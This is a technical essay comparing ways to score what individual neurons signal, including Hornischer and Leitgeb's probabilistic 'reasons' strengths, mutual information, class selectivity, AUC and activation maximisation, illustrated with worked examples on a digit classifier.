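In 1978, Hartry Field proposed that an experience instead fixes the factor by which the odds of *E* change. An experience of strength α multiplies the probability of every possibility in which *E* is true by e^α and that of every other possibility by e^(−α), and we then rescale the results to add up to 1. The odds of *E* therefore change by a factor of e^(2α), which is why the strength formula needs the ½ to recover α. Applying α times the elementary reason for *E* gives exactly Field's update.

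A neuron's reasons vector is more detailed, because each labelled input has its own factor, e^(activation). This amounts to applying Jeffrey's rule with every labelled input as a separate proposition. Philosophers still disagree about whether any fixed set of factors can represent an experience, and Weisberg argued in 2009 that the problem has no solution. A neuron's activations give definite numbers for the formula, but this does not show that they are the right ones.

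### Adding up a group of neurons

Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding the neurons' reasons vectors, so the group's value for an image is the sum of its neurons' activations on that image. They then update on this sum or compute its strengths as they would for a single neuron. In the digit classifier, they treat each layer as a group.

Suppose there are only two possibilities, each with a starting probability of 0.5. A neuron with a reasons vector of (0.55, −0.55) multiplies the odds of the first possibility by 3 and moves the probabilities to (0.75, 0.25). A second neuron with the same vector would, on its own, do the same. The sum of their vectors is (1.10, −1.10), which multiplies the odds by 9 and moves the probabilities to (0.9, 0.1). Updating on one neuron and then the other gives the same result.

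To update on the sum, we multiply the neurons' updated probabilities for each possibility, divide by the prior once for every neuron after the first, and rescale. Hornischer and Leitgeb instead call the result "the convex combination" of the updates on the individual neurons. A convex combination is normally a weighted average, and any weighted average of (0.75, 0.25) with itself is still (0.75, 0.25). This wording error does not affect the formulas, but a reader who took it literally would expect large groups of neurons to have much milder effects than they do. With two possibilities, 128 neurons that each multiply the odds by 1.1 would together multiply them by about 200,000.

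The strengths of individual neurons do not generally add up to the strength of the group, even though their vectors add up to the group's vector. In the example with ten equally probable digits, the reason for "odd" has a strength of 0.39 for the proposition "the digit is 7 or 9", and the reason for "greater than 5" has a strength of 0.52. These add up to 0.91, but the combined reason has a strength of 1.20. Hornischer and Leitgeb acknowledge that aggregation is additive for direct reasons but not, in general, for doxastic ones.

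For two neurons with activations *x* and *y*, the strengths for a label *A* are sure to add up if

mean of e^(*x* + *y*) = (mean of e^*x*) × (mean of e^*y*)

both among the inputs in *A* and among the rest. This holds if the two activations are independent within each of these groups, which is essentially the condition that Good stated for adding weights of evidence. It fails in the example because, among the digits other than 7 and 9, no digit is both odd and greater than 5. It will usually fail in a trained network too. An unusually clear 3 may excite many neurons at once, so their activations on the 3s will be correlated. We therefore can't find a group's strength by adding up the bars in a chart of its neurons' strengths.

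### Counting the same evidence twice

The more serious problem with adding is redundancy. Suppose a layer contains an exact copy of the neuron from the eight-image example in the previous section. Anyone who knows the first neuron's activation learns nothing from the second, but adding their vectors has the same effect as doubling the first neuron's activation. One copy would raise the probability of a 3 from 25% to about 53%, and ten copies would raise it to more than 99.99%.

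Exact copies are rare, but partial overlap should be common. Training randomly zeroes hidden activations, so the digit classifier cannot rely on any single neuron, and this encourages several neurons to respond to the same strokes.

Field's proposal faced the same objection. In 1980, Daniel Garber pointed out that if an experience always multiplies the odds by the same factor, then we can become almost certain of something just by repeating the experience. With a factor of 3 and even odds at the start, five identical glances at a blurred digit would make us 99.6% certain, although we learn nothing new from the later glances. Carl Wagner replied that we learn something only from the first glance, so the factor for each later one should be 1. The equivalent for neurons would be to give the second copy a reasons vector of zeros. But the reasons method uses each neuron's activations as they are,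 regardless of what the other neurons have already contributed.

Leitgeb's published theory would exclude such cases because it adds direct reasons only if they do not overlap. This condition is missing from the abstract of Leitgeb's January 2026 talk on the theory and from the additivity axiom as Hornischer and Leitgeb state it. If reasons are facts, the condition is hard to drop, because combining a fact with itself should give the same fact, whereas adding a vector to itself doubles it. Applying the theory to a layer would therefore require a test for overlap between neurons, which the preprint does not supply.

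The network itself adds activations, which a defender could cite in support of the sum, but it weights them first, and the weights prevent double counting. The logit for 3 is a weighted sum of the 128 hidden activations plus a constant, so its reasons vector is the same weighted sum of the hidden neurons' vectors, apart from the constant, which does not affect strengths. Two copies of a neuron with weights of 0.3 contribute as much to the logit as one with a weight of 0.6, and training can adjust the weights accordingly. Hornischer and Leitgeb's sum gives every neuron a weight of 1. The theory could accommodate other weights, because multiplying a vector by a number between 0 and 1 represents weakening a reason. A weighted sum would be easier to defend as a description of how the network combines its neurons.

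### Do reasons add up?

Philosophers also disagree about whether reasons add up. *"Adding Up" Reasons* (Nair, 2021) begins with cases in which they seem to. In one, you remember a documentary and a travel guide that both described a bird as white, while a friend remembers a textbook that said it was black. The textbook may outweigh either of your sources alone but not both together. In other cases, two reasons together are no stronger than one, or even cancel out.

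In one of Nair's examples of this, John and Bill dislike each other and are rarely found together. Learning that John will attend a party is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will be there, and so is learning that Bill will attend. But the two facts together are no reason to believe it.

Leitgeb claims that his theory avoids the problems others have found with adding reasons, and it can deal with this one. The probabilities in the following table are invented. We represent the news about John by a vector with 2 wherever he attends and −2 wherever he doesn't, and we do the same for Bill.

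| Who attends | Prior | News about John | News about Bill | Sum | After news about John | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7% | 69% |
| Only John | 24% | 2 | −2 | 0 | 88% | 15% |
| Only Bill | 24% | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 15% |
| Neither | 50% | −2 | −2 | −4 | 3% | 1% |

The probability that exactly one of them attends starts at 48%. It rises to 89% after the news about John, and by symmetry the news about Bill alone would have had the same effect. After both pieces of news, it falls to 30%. Each reason has a strength of 1.10 for the proposition, but their combination has a strength of −0.38. Nair's example concerns doxastic strengths, which do not add up even though the vectors do. For the same reason, two neurons could each be evidence for a digit but together be evidence against it.

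This reply does not help with overlapping reasons. Nair quotes a case from Itai Sher in which a patient is deciding whether to have a treatment. One reason for the treatment is that it would prolong the patient's life by at least one year, and another is that it would prolong it by at least two. Adding their weights counts the first year twice. Because of cases like this, Leitgeb needs to restrict himself to non-overlapping reasons. Such cases are also the closest match to a layer of redundant neurons.

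Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that an additive model can accommodate either of two common patterns but not both, and so gives wrong verdicts. In disjunctive cases, we ought to do something if at least one of two factors is present. In conjunctive cases, we ought to do it only if both are.

Keeling's argument is about action, and there are more ways to answer it in a theory of belief. Suppose two reasons each raise our confidence in a claim from 50% to 75%, and together raise it to 90%. One reason is enough if our threshold for accepting the claim is 70%, but we need both if it is 80%. This answers the dilemma only if the threshold may differ between cases. But both patterns certainly occur in neural networks. The digit classifier's max-pooling step is disjunctive because it passes on only the largest value in a patch, so two high values count for no more than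 one. A ReLU neuron is conjunctive if its bias is so negative that no single input can activate it. Adding reasons vectors is therefore a better description of the last hidden layer, which feeds into the logits through a weighted sum, than of the convolutional layers.

### What makes an activation a reason

Leitgeb's uniqueness result fixes the form that reasons must take if they satisfy his axioms, but it doesn't determine which numbers are reasons. We could measure the amount of ink in each of the 1,024 images and compute a strength profile, which would probably be positive for 8 and negative for 1. We would learn something about handwriting, but not whether the classifier treats the amount of ink as a reason for anything. There is a better case for calling an activation a reason, because later layers at least receive it.

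It is also unclear which fact counts as the reason. We can make sense of the formula by imagining that the neuron clicks with a probability proportional to e^(activation). The neuron from the eight-image example might click every time for the image with an activation of 2, 37% of the time for an activation of 1, and 14% of the time for an activation of 0. If we heard a click without seeing the image and applied Bayes' theorem, we would get exactly the neuron's strengths. The click would be a fact, as Leitgeb's theory requires, and clicks from two copies of a neuron would be separate evidence if the copies clicked independently.

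On a given image, a real neuron has one fixed activation instead of clicking, and its copy has the same activation. The example neuron's profile is the same for every image, so it still has a strength of 0.61 for 3 when the network processes an image of a 1, even though the neuron is inactive.

Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time and which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. We compute a strength profile from activations, but it summarises responses to many inputs and so is closer to a disposition. This matters for Chalmers's project because a thought log would need to record what the network represents while it processes a single image.

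Chalmers allows us to interpret a system in this way even if it has no mind. He allows for generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat could have, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. He also allows the content of an attitude to be a set of possible worlds, which is how Hornischer and Leitgeb define propositions. Their method supplies propositions and a number for each, but it assumes the attitude by calling every activation a reason for belief. If a language model's neuron is more active on favourable film reviews, the neuron's profile would be the same whether its activity registered that the review was favourable or prepared the model to write something favourable itself.

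Even if we accept the label, a weak reason for a belief may not be a reason to believe it. *Nair on adding up reasons*, a blog post about Nair's paper, gives the example of a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads. Knowing about this bias raises the probability of heads but would hardly ever make it reasonable to believe the coin will land heads. In a neuron's profile, the same shift from even odds to 60:40 would appear as a strength of 0.20.

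## Scores based on what an observer could learn from a neuron

The reasons method always treats a higher activation as stronger support. Several other scores are based on what an observer could infer about the label from an activation, using past records, and they can rank neurons differently from their strengths.

### Weight of evidence and mutual information

The most direct of these scores applies Turing's weight of evidence to a single activation *x*. Statisticians call it the log-likelihood ratio:

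weight of evidence for *A* = log (probability of *x* on inputs in *A* / probability of *x* on the rest)

In the eight-image example, the neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on the 3s, 1 and 0.5 on the 5s, 0 and 0.5 on the 8s, and 0 on both 1s. An activation of 1 occurs on half of the 3s and on one in six of the other images, so it triples the odds of a 3. An activation of 2 occurs only on a 3, so its weight is infinite, but this is a result of the tiny sample. With more images, we can group similar activations into bins or fit a smooth curve to them.

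This score works well for neurons whose intermediate activations favour a label, but it describes one activation at a time, so a full description of the neuron would need a curve for every label. We could average the weights over all the images with a label, but this average is never negative. For example, if a neuron is inactive on every image labelled 1, its inactivity is evidence for a 1, so the average is high even though high activations are evidence against a 1.

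Mutual information is an average over all activations and labels:

mutual information = sum of *p*(*x*, label) · log₂ [*p*(*x*, label) / (*p*(*x*) · *p*(label))]

Mutual information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With four equally common digits, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the digit. Seeing the example neuron's activation reduces this to 0.84 bits on average, so the activation's mutual information with the digit is 1.16 bits.

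We can also calculate mutual information for one digit against the rest. It is 0.56 bits for 3 and 0.47 bits for 1, out of a possible 0.81, but only 0.31 bits for 5. The neuron is therefore more informative about 1s than about 5s, although it never responds to a 1. Mutual information has no sign, so it does not distinguish a neuron that is active on a digit from one that is silent on it.

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) calculates the score for a real unit by sorting its activations into ten bins and dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the feature, which is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the activation. This division makes scores comparable across features with different numbers of possible values. Because the score has no sign, a separate test checks whether the unit is significantly more or less active for one direction of a target than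 for the other three.

Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high, because chance produces some association between activations and labels. A neuron whose activations are unrelated to the digits would score about 0.06 bits on average with ten activation bins, ten digits and 1,024 images.

### ConceptTracer

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, built an interactive tool that scores neurons by mutual information and tests the results against chance. They use two measures:

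- saliency is the mutual information between a neuron and a concept, scaled to lie between 0 and 1;
- selectivity is the neuron's saliency for that concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts under consideration.

The example neuron's selectivity is 36% for the digit 3, 30% for 1, 20% for 5 and 14% for 8. These percentages depend on the list of concepts. Removing 1 from the list raises the selectivity for 3 to 52%.

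To test for chance, Knauer and colleagues shuffle the labels many times and count how often the score is at least as high as with the real labels. With eight images, we can list every possible labeling. There are 28 ways to choose which two images carry the label 3, and six of them give a mutual information of at least 0.56 bits. A score this high would arise by chance 21% of the time, so eight images are far too few to establish that the neuron is informative about 3s.

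They applied the tool to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, on records from a hospital emergency department. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care, either of these outcomes, and admission. The concepts were 660 diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, from broad groups such as diseases of the circulatory system to specific diagnoses. They studied 192 neurons in each of TabPFN's 24 layers, which gave about three million neuron-concept pairs, and they corrected for this number of comparisons.

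Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. The broad codes had higher selectivities than the detailed ones, but Knauer and colleagues attribute this to the formula, since only 24 broad codes shared the total. They also tried to find the best pairs with sparse probes, which are classifiers that use only a few neurons, but the probes missed the most selective pairs.

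One neuron in the first layer had high saliency and selectivity for a code that covers disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance, and lower values for a related code, volume depletion. Neither measure shows whether the neuron is more or less active for patients with the disorder. A strength profile would show this.

### Class selectivity

Other scores compare a neuron's responses to different classes without estimating probabilities. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

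class selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

The example neuron has a mean activation of 1.5 on the 3s and 0.33 on the other digits, so its index is 1.17 / 1.83, or about 0.64. An index of 0 means the neuron responds equally to all classes on average, and an index of 1 means it responds to only one.

Doubling all the activations leaves the index unchanged, so rescaled copies of a ReLU network have the same indices. Adding a constant does change the index. For example, adding 1 to every activation of the example neuron lowers its index from 0.64 to 0.30. Strengths change when the activations are doubled but not when a constant is added. The index also requires activations that are never negative. With class means of 1 and −1, for example, its denominator would be zero.

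As Morcos and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron with a little information about every class has a low class selectivity index. Suppose a neuron's activation always equals the digit in the image, from 0 to 9. An observer could read off the digit from the activation, so the mutual information between them is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten equally common digits. But the neuron's class selectivity index is (9 − 4) / (9 + 4), or 0.38. Another neuron that is active only on 9s has an index of 1 and mutual information of 0.47 bits.

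The two scores also diverge in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation lowered the class selectivity of the convolutional maps but raised their mutual information with the class. If we used class selectivity alone, we would conclude that batch normalisation made the maps less informative.

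Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, use only the images that activate a neuron most. They take up to 100 images whose activations are at least 70% of the neuron's maximum. Each image gets a weight equal to its activation divided by the maximum, and each class gets a share of the total weight. They then count how many classes it takes, starting with the largest, to reach a chosen share:

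selectivity = (*N* − *M*) / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of images and *M* the number of classes needed. The index is 1 if a single class is enough, and 0 if every image is needed and each belongs to a different class.

In the eight-image example, only one image reaches 70% of the maximum, so the formula becomes 0/0. If we take the top three images instead, the 3s have 75% of the weight and the 5 has 25%. The index is 1 if we require a share of 70%, but 0.5 if we require 80%. With more images the result would be less erratic, but it would still contain no information about inputs that activate the neuron weakly. A neuron could score 1 for ladybirds even if most pictures of ladybirds did not activate it.

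*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports that two measures gave misleadingly high estimates of how selective units are in AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. One measure was precision, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. The other was the class selectivity index. The study covered about 5,200 units and used 721,536 images that AlexNet classified correctly. Even the most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

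For example, suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 10% of the images of one class and on 1% of all other images, and an activation of 0 on the rest. Its class selectivity is 0.09 / 0.11, or 0.82. Yet it is inactive on 90% of the images of that class, and if there are 1,000 equally common classes, 99% of the images that activate it belong to other classes.

Gale and colleagues recommend measures from signal detection theory, such as maximum informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best threshold. It is only 0.09 for the invented unit. For the digit 3 in the eight-image example it is 0.83, because a threshold between 0.5 and 1 selects both 3s and only one of the six other images.

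### The area under the ROC curve

We can avoid choosing a threshold by considering all of them. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the AUROC from the earlier discussion of sampling errors. We can compute it by pairing every image that has the label with every image that lacks it:

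AUC = (pairs in which the image with the label has the higher activation + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Values above 0.5 count in favour of the label and values below 0.5 count against it, so the difference between the AUC and 0.5 works as a signed score.

For the digit 3 in the example, there are 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. The neuron's activation is higher for the 3 in 11 of them and tied in one, so the AUC is 11.5 / 12, or about 0.96.

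*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) describes INVERT, a method that searches for the label, or combination of labels joined with AND, OR and NOT, that has the highest AUC for a neuron. For one neuron in the image classifier ResNet18, the combination "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a broader description, the best combination covered 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82.

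INVERT identified the class of 73.2% of ResNet18's output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Network Dissection, which measures how well the area where a neuron is active overlaps with the object in the picture, identified 19.2%.

AUC also has an established significance test, because it is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, which compares the ranks of two groups. In the eight-image example, only two of the 28 possible choices of images (7%) give an AUC of at least 0.96. The corresponding figure for mutual information was higher, at 21%, because mutual information is high for any kind of association, including labels that fall only on images with intermediate activations.

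The formula that Bykov and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, which matters for ReLU neurons. Suppose a neuron is silent on 80% of images regardless of the label and never has the same positive activation twice. Two random images then tie 64% of the time. Without credit for ties, the AUC is 0.18, which looks like strong evidence against the label. With half credit for each tie, it is 0.5, as it should be. In the eight-image example, giving no credit for ties would lower the AUC for 3 to 0.92.

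Like strength, AUC assumes that either higher or lower activations favour the label. It fails for the invented neuron described earlier, whose activation is usually 1 on images of a 3 and 0 or 2 on other digits. The neuron's AUC for 3 is exactly 0.5, but its activation has 0.21 bits of mutual information with whether the image shows a 3, which is 45% of the maximum.

### Why the scores disagree about the digit 5

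The following table shows the scores computed on the eight images. Morcos and colleagues compute their index only for the class with the highest mean, but the same formula gives a signed value for every digit. The table also includes the correlation between the neuron's activation and each digit's label, which is 1 for images of that digit and 0 for the others.

| Digit | Strength | AUC | Class selectivity | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
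|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 8 | −0.36 | 0.29 | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | −0.52 | 0.08 | −1.00 | −0.56 | 0.47 |

For the digit 5, the strength is slightly negative, while AUC, class selectivity and correlation all favour the class. The difference comes from the image of a 3 with an activation of 2. AUC compares this image with each of the two 5s, and it has the higher activation in both pairs. The 5s compare well enough in the other ten pairs to bring the AUC to 0.67. The size of the gap within a pair doesn't affect the AUC, which would be the same if this image's activation were 3 or 300. In the calculation of strength, however, this one image outweighs the low activations of the 8s and 1s.

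The neuron whose activation equals the digit shows the same effect on a larger scale. Its AUC is above 0.5 for every digit from 5 to 9, but its strength is positive only for 8 and 9. When a neuron's activations are widely spread, its strength is positive only for labels near the top of its range.

In the eight images, activations of 0.5 and 1 triple the odds of a 5, while activations of 0 and 2 never occur with a 5. The neuron's evidence for a 5 is therefore in the middle of its range. A single signed number cannot express this, so neither sign is a good summary of what an observer would learn about 5s from the images.

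### Two neurons in opposite orders

Strength and AUC can also disagree about which of two neurons is the better evidence for a label. Suppose both neurons have normally distributed activations with the same standard deviation on images with the label as on images without it. The first has a mean of 1 with the label and 0 without it, and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second has means of 2 and 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With equal spreads,

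strength = ½ (difference of means)

AUC = Φ (difference of means / (√2 · standard deviation))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 2 |
| Strength | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| AUC | almost exactly 1 | 0.76 |
| Errors with a threshold halfway between the means | about 1 in 3.5 million | 31% |

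The second neuron has twice the strength, but the first is far more useful to an observer. The weight of evidence makes the gap even clearer. For normal distributions with equal spreads, it is

weight = (difference of means / variance) × (*x* − midpoint between the means)

When the first neuron has an activation of 1, the weight is 50, which multiplies the odds of the label by e^50. When the second has an activation of 2, the weight is 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.65. The weight depends on the variance, but the strength does not, because the two equal variances cancel. If the label covers a tenth of the images, the mutual information is about 0.47 bits for the first neuron and 0.06 bits for the second.

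This reversal happens because strength depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. If we multiply the first neuron's activations by 3, its strength rises to 1.5, which is higher than the second neuron's, while both AUCs stay the same. If we divide each neuron's activations by its standard deviation within each group, the strengths become 5 and 0.5, in the same order as the AUCs. But standardising does not remove every disagreement, since the strength for the label 5 in the eight-image example stays negative.

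The strength can reflect a real difference between the two neurons. If both have the same outgoing weight to a logit, the label shifts the second neuron's contribution to that logit by twice as much on average. Someone interested in the size of this shift has a reason to prefer a score that depends on scale, though it would then make sense to include the outgoing weight too.

### Which scores pass basic checks

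Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores that researchers use, or could use, to judge whether a concept is a good description of a neuron. They started with a concept that fits the neuron and damaged its labels in two ways:

- in the missing labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which makes the concept too narrow;
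- in the extra labels test, they added the label to random other inputs until about twice as many had it, which makes the concept too broad.

A reliable score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

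Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, intersection over union (the Jaccard similarity between the inputs that activate a neuron and those with the label), and the area under the precision-recall curve. The version of AUC that INVERT uses failed the missing labels test because it decreased for only 53% of the neurons in real models. The difference between a neuron's mean activations with and without the concept also failed, decreasing for 60%. Strength, class selectivity and mutual information were not among the 18 scores tested.

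The failures mostly involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every image with a label and 0 on all others, so its AUC is 1. If the label covers a tenth of the images and we remove half of the labels, the AUC falls to 0.97. If the label covers only one image in a thousand, the AUC falls to 0.99975, which is too small a change to pass, because the mislabelled images are a tiny share of the images without the label. Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.7 in both cases.

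The strength of this neuron behaves much like its AUC. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.46 for the common label, but only to 0.4996 for the rare one. We should expect this, because for small activations a strength is close to half the difference of means, which failed the same test. The problem is mild for digits, but in a classifier with 1,000 classes, a high strength for one class would be poor evidence that the neuron responds only to that class.

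The tests check whether a concept completely describes a neuron, whereas a strength profile can be positive for both 3 and 7. This difference is a reasonable defence of using the profile only to see which labels a neuron gives evidence for, but not of naming the neuron after the label with the highest strength.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known concepts, such as output neurons. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while INVERT's version of AUC reached 0.76 and the difference of means 0.70. Correlation also has the advantages of being signed and staying the same when we rescale a neuron. But it is zero for the neuron that responds to 3s with an intermediate activation. Oikarinen and colleagues also describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

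Studies that show people only a neuron's most activating images have a different weakness, because they don't penalize descriptions that are too broad. In one example, a neuron is active on pictures of dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The active images all show pets, which are also animals, so "pets" and "animals" both get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues call this score recall. Gale and colleagues call essentially the same score precision, because they treat the activation, rather than the label, as the prediction.

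To avoid this problem, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used human ratings to estimate correlations over all inputs. Having three people rate every image would cost about $600 for a single description of one neuron. They cut the cost about 150-fold by focusing on the images that affect the correlation most and by accounting for the raters' errors, which they estimated at 13%. Images in datasets such as MNIST already have class labels, so there is no need to pay for ratings and little reason to judge neurons by their top images alone.

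The following table compares the scores. Rescaling means multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same positive number, and any bin edges by that number too.

| Score | Signed? | Affected by rescaling? | Dependence on top activations | Use of the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Yes | Yes | High, and higher for widely spread activations | Yes, but with exponential weights |
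| Weight of evidence of one activation | Yes | No | None in particular | Yes, with a separate value for each activation |
| Mutual information, including ConceptTracer's saliency and selectivity | No | No | None in particular | Yes |
| Class selectivity (Morcos and colleagues) | Only if computed for every class | No | Moderate, through the means | No, only class means |
| Class selectivity (Rafegas and colleagues) | No | No | Complete | No |
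| AUC | Yes, relative to 0.5 | No | Low | Only the order of the activations |
| Correlation | Yes | No | Moderate, through the means and the spread | No, only means and the overall spread |

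## Comparison with activation maximisation

Unlike strengths, AUC and mutual information, activation maximisation doesn't need labelled inputs. It finds inputs that make a neuron respond as strongly as possible, either by synthesising them or by searching a dataset. A person or another model then has to work out what these inputs have in common.

### Synthesising an input

Erhan and colleagues introduced the synthetic version in 2009, and many researchers call its results feature visualisations. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, describe the procedure, which is a form of gradient ascent:

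1. Fill an image with random pixels.
2. Run the network on the image and record the neuron's activation.
3. Calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the activation.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising.

Without some restriction, more extreme pixel values could keep raising the activation forever. One solution is to penalise large pixel values:

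best image = the *x* that maximises activation(*x*) − λ · (sum of the squared pixel values of *x*)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If a neuron simply adds up the pixels with weights *w*, the best image is *w* / 2λ, so the picture is a copy of the neuron's weights. Neurons in deeper layers have no such simple solution, and the search can end in noise that means nothing to a person. Later versions therefore blur the image after each step, or search only among images that a second network, trained to generate natural pictures, can produce. The popular version by Olah and colleagues (2017) can also make several different pictures for one neuron. All of these choices affect the picture, so it partly reflects what its designers thought a good picture should look like.

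### Searching a dataset

The alternative is to run the network on every image in a dataset and keep those with the highest activations. This method can use the same stored activations that a strength profile uses. In the eight-image example, the top image is the 3 with an activation of 2, followed by another 3 and a 5 that tie at 1. Rescaling the neuron would change its strengths but not this order.

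Zhou and Kainz point out that this method does not measure how similar the selected images are, and that people may interpret them differently. Running the network on a whole training set also takes a long time.

### What each method can find

Activation maximisation can reveal patterns that nobody has labelled. Suppose a neuron in the digit classifier responds to slanted strokes, which are equally common in all ten digits. Its strengths are all close to zero, so it looks uninformative. But its most activating images all show slanted handwriting, and someone looking at them might notice the slant. The reasons method could find this pattern only if the dataset recorded the slant of each image.

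A strength profile shows evidence against a class more clearly than activation maximisation does. The neuron described earlier, with an activation of 1 on nine digits and 0 on the tenth, has a strength of −0.5 for the tenth. Its most activating images show a mixture of the other nine digits, and a person would have to notice that one is missing. A small selection makes the absence hard to interpret, because nine randomly chosen images lack any given digit 39% of the time. Bringing this below 5% takes 29 images.

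Top images can also suggest the wrong concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons, which automated methods may label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. To avoid this, the method pairs each top image with a similar image on which the neuron's activation is below average, such as a cat without a carton, and looks for what differs.

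A strength profile has a similar problem if the dataset has a label for cats but not for cartons. Suppose the neuron's activation is 1 on images with a carton and 0 on others, and cartons appear in 20% of cat images and 1% of other images. Its strength for "cat" is then 0.14. This correctly measures the evidence the neuron gives for the label, but it doesn't identify what the neuron responds to.

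*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks a proposed concept by generating new images of it and measuring how reliably the neuron responds. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The response rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so only the coat passed. In a layer of ResNet-50, the method's concepts had an average response rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best existing method. Part of this lead comes from using the same measure to discard concepts.

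### How much people learn from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well such pictures help people predict a neuron's response. They used Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They averaged each convolutional map to one number per image, so each map counts as one neuron in this report's terms.

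Participants saw reference pictures that activated the neuron as strongly and as weakly as possible, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the reference pictures were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs from the dataset. Guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 had the same result. Experts did no better than laypeople. With a single reference picture, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs.

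In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021), synthetic pictures helped people predict a neuron's response a little, but there was no sign that they conveyed its causes better than photographs do. Supporters of synthetic pictures argue that they isolate the cause, whereas a photograph of a dog shows the eyes and the face together. In each trial, the 323 crowdworkers saw two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy they thought would activate the neuron more. They were right 60% of the time without reference pictures, 68% with synthetic pictures, and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which included ordinary photographs.

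Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task with nine models, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all the models, and it was higher than with synthetic pictures wherever the study tested both. Larger models and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand.

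These figures come from easy cases, because the two photographs in each trial were from opposite extremes of the neuron's range. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply.

Hornischer and Leitgeb do not compare their profiles with such pictures, but we can work out how a profile would do on the same task in the eight-image example. If we choose the image whose digit has the higher strength, we get 22 of the 24 pairs with different digits right, counting each tie as half. But the profile cannot help us choose between two images of the same digit. One of the 3s has twice the activation of the other, and a picture of what the neuron responds to might show why.

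### When the pictures mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can modify it so that its synthetic pictures show arbitrary patterns, while its performance on ordinary photographs hardly changes. This is possible because synthetic pictures look unlike photographs and usually produce much higher activations, so the network can process them differently.

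A modification that leaves a network's activations on photographs almost the same would barely affect strengths computed from those photographs. But someone could hide a ReLU neuron's strengths by rescaling the neuron.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem with activation maximisation in an unmodified network, Inception V1. They made a synthetic picture for each of its output neurons, whose correct classes are known. If the picture for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

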